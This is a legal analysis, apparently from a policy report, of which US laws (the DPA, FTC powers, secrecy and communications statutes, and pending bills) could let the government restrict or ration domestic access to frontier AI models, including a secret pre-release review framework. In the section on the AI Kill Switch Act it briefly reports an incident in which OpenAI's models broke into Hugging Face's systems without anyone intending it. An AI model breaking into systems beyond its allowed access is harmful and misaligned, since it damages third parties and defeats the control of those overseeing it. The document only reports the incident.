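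President Biden used this section in Executive Order 14110, his October 2023 order on AI. The order told Commerce to collect reports from companies training very large models, generally those using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. That ended the program but left section 705 intact, so a President could start a similar one while the section remains in force.

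The reporting duty in section 705 cannot block access. A developer that files a complete report has complied and can release its model immediately, whatever the report reveals. Officials could not lawfully turn the duty into a waiting period, because the section gives them no power to approve or refuse anything.

Reports can still help the government restrict access, because data on server capacity and customers would give officials the evidence they need for the findings in section 4511(b). The data could also show which infrastructure operators already use a model. A developer might object that the government really wanted the data for a purpose outside the Act, such as export enforcement or a safety review, but that objection would often fail because the power to study industrial capacity is broad.

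### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708, now section 4558, lets competing companies cooperate for national defense with some protection from antitrust law. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Companies can then meet under government supervision to write an agreement. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government must also publish the agreement.

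In a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trump made a finding in almost exactly these words, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The memorandum came one day before Commerce's letter to Anthropic, but it concerned munitions and supply chains, so it is hard to read as a finding about AI models.

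If the administration made such a finding for AI, section 708 could support a common access policy. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might agree to give the same infrastructure operators early access to models that are good at finding software flaws. Without section 708's protection, a firm that all three turned away could sue them for a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. Under an approved agreement, each developer could defend itself by proving that it was carrying out the agreement, unless it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. FEMA arranged an agreement of this kind in August 2020 to make and distribute medical supplies.

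A voluntary agreement under Section 708 binds only the companies that join, and it gives the government no power to order anyone's exclusion. A developer that picks its own early customers without coordinating with rivals usually has little need for the section's antitrust defense. The defense does not cover informal lists that officials and developers put together without following Section 708's procedures. The section is therefore useful mostly for coordination, and its publication and approval requirements would make an access program much easier for outsiders to examine than the present one.

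### An order reserving 60 percent of capacity

Suppose foreign hackers are attacking American water and power systems, and a frontier model is unusually good at finding the flaws they use. The government decides to reserve 60 percent of the developer's server capacity for listed infrastructure operators.

The legal steps would be roughly these. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that protecting these systems is a national defense program. Commerce prepares a plan that describes the shortage, the capacity it will allocate, how long the order will last and the likely effect on civilian customers. If the order amounts to control of general distribution, Commerce makes the findings in section 4511(b) and the President approves them. Commerce then sends the developer a set-aside, which reserves capacity for rated orders. The private operators on the list therefore also need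 authorization to place rated orders.

Suppose the developer can handle 100 units of work at peak, ordinary customers want 75, and the operators want only 10. There is no shortage, because total demand is 85. The set-aside would reserve 60 units for the operators, leaving 50 of them idle and only 40 units for customers who want 75. The government could not honestly make the second finding, because the developer could have met all the demand without an order.

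Now suppose the attacks raise the operators' demand to 55 units, bringing total demand to 130, more than the developer can supply. Rated orders alone would give the operators their 55 units and leave 45 for everyone else, while the set-aside would leave 40. The government would have to justify that five-unit difference. Its best argument is that urgent rated orders arriving without warning could cut off civilian customers in the middle of their work, while a fixed set-aside lets the developer plan. That argument is reasonable, and it is stronger if the developer may sell reserved time that no operator has claimed.

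Under this order, the citizen in Ohio from Case A could still buy access. She might get slower answers or a lower usage cap, and she might pay more, since the Act does not let the President control prices without Congress's approval. Commerce's rule against retail rationing would keep officials from deciding which households came first, but the developer could decide that itself and might well drop cheap consumer plans to keep its business customers. If she lost service she had paid for, section 4557 would protect the developer from damages for complying with the order, even if a court later found the order invalid. Citizenship would make no difference, so the engineer on a work visa in Case B would be in the same position as an ordinary customer.

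The security firm in Case D would lose more. Its rival, if listed, would have guaranteed service during an emergency, when customers most need security work. The firm would have to compete for the remaining 40 percent, and the order would not require the developer to sell it any. The firm could ask Commerce for an exception on the ground of exceptional hardship, or argue that a list of infrastructure operators should include a security company only if it was protecting the listed systems. If the government could show that the rival was already doing this work for several utilities, the preference would have a national defense rationale.

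If the firm is small, it could also invoke the Act's requirement that, when the President allocates a material, small businesses get a fair share, as far as practicable, in proportion to what they receive under normal conditions. The government could reply that a newly released model has no normal conditions to measure, so the firm's usual share was zero. The firm could then point to its use of the developer's earlier models, which seems the fairer comparison.

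The government could avoid much of this by buying the capacity, if Congress provided enough money. It could place a rated order for server time, which would take priority over the developer's other work, and give that time to the operators it chose without regulating anyone else's purchases. The citizen and the excluded firm could still face a shortage, but they would have weaker grounds for calling it an unlawful allocation.

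The set-aside would become much harder to defend if Commerce also barred the developer from serving anyone outside the list. The Ohio buyer and the security firm would then lose access even when servers were idle, so the government could no longer justify their exclusion by a shortage of capacity. It would have to argue that Title I lets the President withhold a service from people who might misuse it, and neither the Korean War quotas nor the 2020 rule on masks went that far.

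## What other laws could be used, and what would the bills in Congress add?

The government has options besides ECRA, IEEPA and the DPA, and some of them apply to dealings between Americans. The Institute for Law & AI considers conditions on federal funding, which bind only those who accept the money, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promising. It considers the Communications Act and the Atomic Energy Act somewhat less promising.

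The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including in ordinary sales between US states. If a developer lied about its safeguards, the FTC could order it to stop making the false claims. The agency could also try to treat the release of a dangerous model as unfair, but it would have to show that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. A model that lets a few customers attack everyone else might meet that test, but the test provides no way to decide which customers should get early access.

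### Secrecy laws that reach private information

Officials cannot use the executive order on classified information to classify a model that a company trains with its own money, because the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Congress has passed two laws that do cover information private citizens create themselves.

The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data," which is data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, or the use of that material for energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the law protects it from the start, without any official decision. Passing it on, even to an American, is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The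 Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

In 1979, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, but about six months later the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed a similar account. No appeals court ruled on whether the Act can be used to stop a citizen from publishing such information.

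The Act lists a "model" among the things that can incorporate Restricted Data. Congress presumably meant a physical replica, but the government could argue that the Act also covers weights from which a user can extract a bomb design. That argument might support an injunction against publishing the weights, even to Americans. It would be a weak reason to close a hosted service, since the developer could usually comply by blocking answers about nuclear weapons. The argument would not cover Mythos 5's hacking skills.

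The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies only when someone files a patent application. If the head of a defense agency, or of another agency the President has designated, believes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the applicant to keep it secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. Applicants who obey can claim compensation. Breaking the order can lead to loss of the patent and up to two years in prison.

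A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act stops one American from telling another about an invention. But developers can avoid the Act by not seeking patents, and they already keep their weights and many of their training methods as trade secrets. Even if an order covered a training method, a customer who only types questions into the finished model would not learn the method.

### Emergency control of communications

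Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now section 606 of title 47, lets the President take over communications in a crisis. Under section 606(c), the President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. Roosevelt used this power after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Section 606(d) covers "any facility or station for wire communication," but only after the President proclaims a state or threat of war.

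Hosted access mostly travels over cables, and the Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services incidental to sending a message. The government could argue that a developer's data center is a wire communication facility. If that argument succeeded, the President could close the data center to Americans and foreigners alike, or put a federal department in control of it and compensate the owner. The department might then be able to decide who used the model.

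The argument has a weak point because a data center that runs a model exists to compute answers, and sending them is only the last step. The need for the President to proclaim a threat of war is an even larger obstacle. Such a proclamation is a much graver act than declaring an emergency under IEEPA, and issuing one to control a software product would invite doubts about whether the threat was real.

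Officials might prefer section 606(c), which a President can invoke more easily. It lets the President suspend or amend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation, which includes every server. But the President can close a device only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles."

### The President's own power

If no statute fits, the President can rely only on the Constitution. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and said that a President must meet force with force without waiting for Congress. If a foreign intelligence service were using a model in a Virginia data center to attack the power grid, and the developer could not stop it, a court might well accept a brief shutdown on the same reasoning.

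An access list is a much harder case because it keeps out people whom nobody suspects, for weeks, when no attack is under way. President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an international court's judgment, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the interests behind the directive, though "plainly compelling," did not give the President power to make domestic law. A presidential order with no statute behind it would also carry no penalty, since only Congress can make disobedience a federal crime.

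### Supply-chain risk designations

The government uses a supply-chain risk designation to warn federal agencies that buying from a company is dangerous. After the dispute over military use of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, winning one case and losing the other.

The California case concerned three actions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that defense contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On March 3 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 of title 10, which lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. The section defines that risk as the risk that "an adversary"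 may sabotage or subvert those systems.

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), granted summary judgment to Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions. The government's risk assessment had relied on the claim that Anthropic kept access to its models after delivering them. By the time of the ruling, no one disputed that this was false, and the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining rationale was that officials could not trust a company that had criticized them in the press.

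Lin held that the actions were unlawful retaliation for speech. She found that the First Amendment test giving the government some leeway over speech by its own employees and contractors did not apply, and that Anthropic would win under it anyway. She also found that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, without showing any urgency that excused this. The designation also failed under section 3252 because Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk and the Pentagon had conceded procedural errors.

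The government's conduct also weakened its case. Hegseth had earlier treated Anthropic as essential to national security when he threatened to use the DPA. Immediately after the designation, officials were negotiating a contract with the company and told it "we are very close here." The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. However, Lin rejected a separate claim that the actions violated the separation of powers and accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes.

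The other designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Challenges to such designations go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 a panel upheld the designation two to one. According to HSF Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

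A difference in the statutes may partly explain why the two rulings seem to conflict. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so officials need not treat the supplier as an adversary. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. Every developer can influence its models before delivery and again with each new version, and Lin saw no reason to single out Anthropic for a risk that all vendors share. The government's best reply is that a buyer has more reason to worry about this ability when the seller has openly opposed the buyer's plans.

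On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic therefore remains designated under the 2018 law, although Lin ruled the other designation unlawful.

Both laws let an agency exclude a supplier from certain federal contracts and tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on them, but neither restricts the public. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not affect the citizen in Ohio. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public in June, more than three months after the designations. The security firm in Case D might have to keep Claude out of a Pentagon project but could still use it for its other customers.

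Hegseth's order to contractors came closest to limiting domestic access, because so many American companies do some defense work. Lin called it a "secondary boycott" and held that it exceeded what Congress had authorized. If it had been lawful, the government could have cut a developer off from a large part of the economy without any law about AI, by making companies choose between that developer and the Pentagon. The developer would still have decided which models to offer everyone else.

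### What the pending bills would supply

Four main bills or drafts in Congress would give the government direct power to stop a model, and none has become law.

| Bill | Sponsor and latest step | Who decides | When the government could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan; revised in November | Commerce Department | When a model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards |
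| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff; announced December 3 | A new regulator in Commerce | Before any covered release, which needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft released December 2 | Secretary of Commerce and CAISI | When a model falls short of federal standards or poses a "serious and immediate danger" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu and others; introduced July 23 | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | When a system could cause "catastrophic harm" |

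The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It placed heavier duties on developers that spend more. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, reported that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment and would override some new state laws. Trahan's revision would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

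The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to test models. Because the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, officials could block a model as dangerous without first telling developers what requirements to meet. Developers would have more freedom until officials objected, but then they would have less to cite in their defense.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That seems right about the timing of releases, but approving a model is different from approving the companies that may use it first, and approving companies caused most of the trouble in Case D. A regulator might claim the power to approve a model only for a list of named customers, so the conditions the bill's final text allows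 would matter a great deal.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could require developers to keep growth in their models' capabilities within set limits. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures, including the standards for judging models, would not take effect for 18 months.

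According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the AI Kill Switch Act responds to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, without anyone intending it. The bill would let DHS shut down or restrict a risky system (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator John Kennedy planned a separate Senate kill switch bill in September.

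The House bill's "catastrophic harm" standard is much broader than the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" because it depends on what a system is capable of doing. A very capable model might meet the House standard from the day of its release onward, even if its safeguards had never failed. Supporters of a capability test can answer that officials who wait for an immediate danger may act too late, since an autonomous attack can spread in minutes. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects to the SAFE AI outline because its summaries don't specify what evidence would prove a serious and immediate danger.

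How long a restriction lasts would depend partly on its type. A model that needs approval under the MONITOR Act stays off the market until the regulator agrees, so without a deadline, delay could have the same effect as a refusal. An emergency order interrupts a service that people already use, and a fixed expiry date would protect those users most. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" when they released their outline, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That phrase suggests some way to contest an order, but it does not set a time limit or name a court.

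If the enacted law does not mention court review, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would normally apply. The APA governs how agencies act and how courts review them, and it usually lets a company challenge a final order that harms it. Congress can narrow that right or strengthen it, for example by making an emergency order lapse unless a judge extends it.

All four proposals would apply to the citizen in Ohio, because they regulate the model whether or not a foreign customer or a border is involved. But they would treat her like everyone else. As their sponsors and reporters describe them, they would let the government decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and they contain no test for choosing between two American companies that both want the model.

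The bills are unlikely to pass this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the main Senate bills to move. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

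### Do the bills prove that present law falls short?

Critics of the June order can cite the bills as evidence that the Secretary of Commerce does not already have the power to block a dangerous model. If the Secretary did, members of both parties would have little reason to draft a law granting it.

Courts usually give this kind of evidence little weight. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court noted that Congress's failure to act supports several equally reasonable conclusions, including that existing law already does what the proposal would do. Members of Congress also sponsor bills to add penalties or to limit a power they think the executive is abusing. Like the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act, a 2026 bill is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

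The Court has sometimes relied on Congress's inaction, but on much longer records. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), it upheld a tax ruling against racially discriminatory schools partly because Congress had left the ruling alone for 12 years while members introduced at least 13 bills to overturn it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), it held that the Food and Drug Administration had no power over tobacco. It relied on bills Congress had rejected, but also on six tobacco laws Congress had passed over 35 years on the understanding that the agency lacked that power.

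Congress has no comparable record on frontier models. It has neither rejected the four proposals nor passed a series of AI laws that assume the executive cannot restrict access. The government could not rely much on Congress's silence since June either, because six months is too short to show that Congress approved of an order that Commerce withdrew after 18 days.

The bills are more useful to a court as a comparison. They would give a named official power over the release of a model, whoever the customer is, and they describe the danger that justifies an order. A judge can compare them with ECRA or the DPA to see how Congress might write such a power, but must still decide from the text of the older laws whether they already grant it.

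## Does a "voluntary" access list need legal authority?

Congress has given no official the power to approve an AI model, but since June officials have influenced who gets new models because developers agreed to let them. If a developer freely consults the government about its early customers, officials need no statute to give their views, and any dispute over a customer left out is between that customer and the developer. If the developer agrees because it fears what the government would do if it refused, the government is itself restricting access and needs a law that permits it.

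### What the order provides for

President Trump signed EO 14409 ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems count as "covered frontier models," based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate," so a company may have to ask whether its model is covered.

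Participating developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model and can "collaborate" with officials to select the trusted partners that get it early. Under the order, those 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners," though news reports often describe them as coming before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer could comply while the public waited for months.

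The order contains no test for choosing partners beyond its aims of secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help obtaining such tools. That gives some idea of whom the drafters had in mind, but a security firm still could not tell whether it qualified.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The government can cite this as proof that the program is voluntary, but the disclaimer covers only section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including BIS's power over exports. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company left off a list cannot sue under it.

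Even a wholly voluntary program needs some legal authority, because agencies may spend money only on purposes Congress has approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new cybersecurity clearinghouse in the next fiscal year. This is probably a modest obstacle, since the National Institute of Standards and Technology already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. The report also warns that a voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join, which gives officials a reason to pressure any company that stays out.

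### From GPT-5.6 to the August framework

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch on June 26, before officials had written a framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open one until the government made its request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes his post and a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. "Green light" is the reporter's phrase, and the government has published no document granting permission.

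On July 14 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that EO 14409 had called for. It coordinates work by AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute patches. Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan group, is suing for records of these programs. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the announcement named no participating companies, terms of participation or legal authority.

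Three days later, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two unnamed people who claimed that the administration was now choosing which companies got new models. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called participation voluntary. Both accounts could be true, because the sources were describing control over the list of early users, which the denial does not clearly address.

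According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's source also expected GOLD EAGLE to let the White House decide which companies get new models. Nothing in the order gives the clearinghouse that job, since the section on GOLD EAGLE covers only software flaws. The source may have confused two programs that began within weeks of each other, or the clearinghouse may have taken on work that its public description omits.

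A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting the next day, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Officials did not plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies they had not invited did not know what it contained.

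Almost everything known about those contents comes from unnamed people. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that developers would limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would share the review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That exemption makes practical sense, because a developer cannot keep an access list for weights it has already released to the public.

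In September, The Information found that companies wanted to become trusted partners but could not learn how the program worked. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Stan (2026) also reported, in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, that later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review before giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

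### The suit for the framework's text

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with four agencies for the framework's text, the terms and participants of both programs, and any document identifying their legal authority. It sued the agencies in federal court in Washington on September 1. In its complaint, the group argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify" and that excluded companies cannot know why officials excluded them.

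Protect Democracy asked the judge in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) to order the government to produce the records by September 30, arguing that they would lose much of their value as each new model passed through an unseen process. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

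Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, describes the government's letter of October 30. Officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. They withheld one of these, a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," under three FOIA exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal deliberations.

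A White House official told Axios in August that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified things to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the framework contains classified information. The government could answer that a few passages describe the NSA's classified threshold. But agencies must normally release whatever they can separate from the secret parts, and here they claimed they could separate nothing.

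The exemption for internal deliberations fits poorly too, because officials had finished the framework and shown it to outside companies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court held that documents exchanged between an agency and Indian tribes were not internal, because the tribes were seeking water that others also wanted. AI companies seem at least as self-interested when they discuss rules for their own products.

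The index also includes a May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security, and Bot Mutiny reports that it contains a discussion of authorities involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. So government lawyers discussed legal authority before Trump signed, but their conclusions remain secret. The government had released nothing by early November. If Protect Democracy wins its FOIA case, the public will get the text and possibly the names of the partners, but the judge will decide only whether agencies may keep the records secret, not whether the program is lawful.

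### When a request becomes an order

The Supreme Court has drawn the line between persuasion and coercion mainly in cases about speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent notices to a book distributor listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecutions. The police received copies of the lists, an officer visited to ask what he had done, and he stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to punish anyone, and Rhode Island argued that it was only giving legal advice. The Court called the notices "thinly veiled threats" and held that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary. The publishers brought the case, although the commission had sent the notices to their distributor.

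*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. According to the National Rifle Association's complaint, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's suit proceed. The test is whether an official's conduct, in context, could be "reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action." Lower courts had considered the official's words and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The justices found these factors useful but not exhaustive. Vullo's power to punish real violations was no defense, because she had allegedly offered leniency in return for cutting off the NRA.

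*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to prove that government pressure caused a company's decision. Two states and five social media users sued because federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had often begun before officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to the government.

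All three are First Amendment cases, while the main complaint about an access list is that officials used a power Congress never gave them. The reasoning still carries over fairly well, because if a command needs legal authority, officials cannot avoid that requirement by phrasing the command as an invitation. A federal appeals court in Washington took this view in *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999). The workplace safety agency had offered thousands of employers a much lower chance of inspection if they adopted safety programs that went beyond legal requirements. The court held that the offer was in practice a rule, and that its voluntary form was "but a veil for the threat it obscures."

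### Did developers have a free choice?

The government's words mostly support the claim that the list is voluntary. The order uses the word "voluntary" and disclaims licensing, and OpenAI described a request. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that on September 30 six companies signed a separate White House pledge on audits and internal controls that was only "morally binding." That pledge suggests the administration was not trying to rule by command.

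The developers also had their own reasons to move slowly. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few dozen organizations in April, before there was an order, and OpenAI ran a similar program, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. A court following *Murthy* would ask whether OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 in stages anyway. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed course at the government's request, which shows that the request changed the outcome but not that a threat did.

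The evidence of a threat begins with the June 12 letter, which came two weeks before OpenAI's launch. Nobody needed to mention the letter for it to be a threat. According to PYMNTS, an unnamed AI policy adviser who works with the major labs thought the labs were "walking on eggshells." This is one person's impression of how the labs felt, but a court would consider this kind of reaction under *Vullo*.

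Kessler, who runs export controls as head of BIS, gave the most direct evidence at the July House hearing. According to S&P Global, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. He thus answered a question about compulsion by describing what could happen to companies that refuse.

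Kessler may have been reminding companies that BIS has these powers whether or not they take part, which an official is allowed to do. If a developer keeps its model from government testers, BIS also knows less about the risk and could reasonably become more cautious. But Kessler tied the consequence to skipping the process, not to any danger in a particular model. BIS may require a license because a foreign military intelligence service might get hold of an item, and a developer's refusal to join a voluntary program doesn't establish that risk.

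The government would also be unwise to argue that export law does not cover hosted access or sales to Americans and that the threat was therefore empty. The commission in *Bantam Books* lost even though it had no power to punish anyone. Since the June shutdown, developers have known how much a legally doubtful order can affect them before a court rules on it.

Critics with quite different politics concluded early that the framework was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day GPT-5.6 launched, recalls its writer's prediction that EO 14409 would amount to an involuntary preapproval system and argues that events have borne this out. The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, but thinks that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done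 the same.

Whether a developer was coerced depends partly on timing. OpenAI's June launch is hard to call coerced on the public record, because the only threat then was the example made of Anthropic, and OpenAI itself spoke of a request. Anthropic had less freedom, because Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the license requirement if it broke its commitments, which included giving the government earlier access to major new models. A developer that joined the August framework did so after Kessler's remark, and could make a fairly strong case that it had no real choice about the review.

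That case would not automatically cover the partner list, because giving the government a month of testing and letting it help choose customers are separate steps in the order, and Kessler referred to the whole path without distinguishing them. The best evidence on this point would be letters or messages showing what happened when a developer resisted officials' views about a particular customer.

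### If the choice was not free

If officials coerced a developer, the access list becomes the government's own restriction and needs a statute. EO 14409 cannot supply that authority, and section 3(c) would hurt the government's case because the President wrote there that the section authorizes no mandatory system. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without invoking an existing statute or getting a new law, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. The legal point seems right, at least for customers who are US persons, because ECRA and IEEPA do not cover an ordinary sale to them and nobody has followed the steps that the DPA requires. The courts may be slower than predicted, since a court must first find someone entitled to sue and a decision it can review as final agency action.

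Officials may also have skipped required procedures. In the *Chamber of Commerce* case, the court struck down the safety program because the agency had not invited public comment first. The government would reply that comment rules exempt military and foreign affairs functions. That exemption might cover the NSA's classified test, but it applies less naturally to deciding whether an Ohio bank or a Texas security firm gets a product first.

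A list that developers joined freely would not need a statute, but the Constitution would still limit what officials could do with it. Suppose the developer in Case D proposed the security firm as a partner, and an official rejected it because its founder had criticized the President. That would be retaliation for speech, which Judge Lin found the government had committed against Anthropic, and the program's voluntary label would be no defense. The Center for American Progress gives a similar example, in which the Republican National Committee becomes a trusted partner before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened, but because the criteria and the names are both secret, an excluded organization would have great difficulty finding out.

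### Antitrust risk for the developers

The developers themselves face a risk under antitrust law. A company may normally choose its customers, so OpenAI did not violate that law merely by starting with about 20 firms. But competitors that agree on whom to turn away may violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. Courts condemn some of these boycotts almost automatically, mostly when the companies control something that others need in order to compete. In other cases, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and a genuine security reason would carry considerable weight.

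The antitrust risk arises because the same officials consult each developer about partners. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had joined a boycott of warehouse clubs. Toys "R" Us had organized the boycott by dealing with each maker separately, but each had agreed on the understanding that its rivals would too. If officials told Anthropic and Google which companies OpenAI was leaving out, and each left them out on the understanding that the others would too, an excluded company could make a similar argument. Agreeing to a common review procedure, which is all that Fortune reported of the August meeting, is much less risky.

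Government encouragement would not protect developers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices and argued that federal officials had known of the plan and approved. The Supreme Court held that they would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it, because Congress had provided a formal way to get approval and the companies had not used it. Section 708 of the DPA now provides developers with a formal route, which an informal list does not follow.

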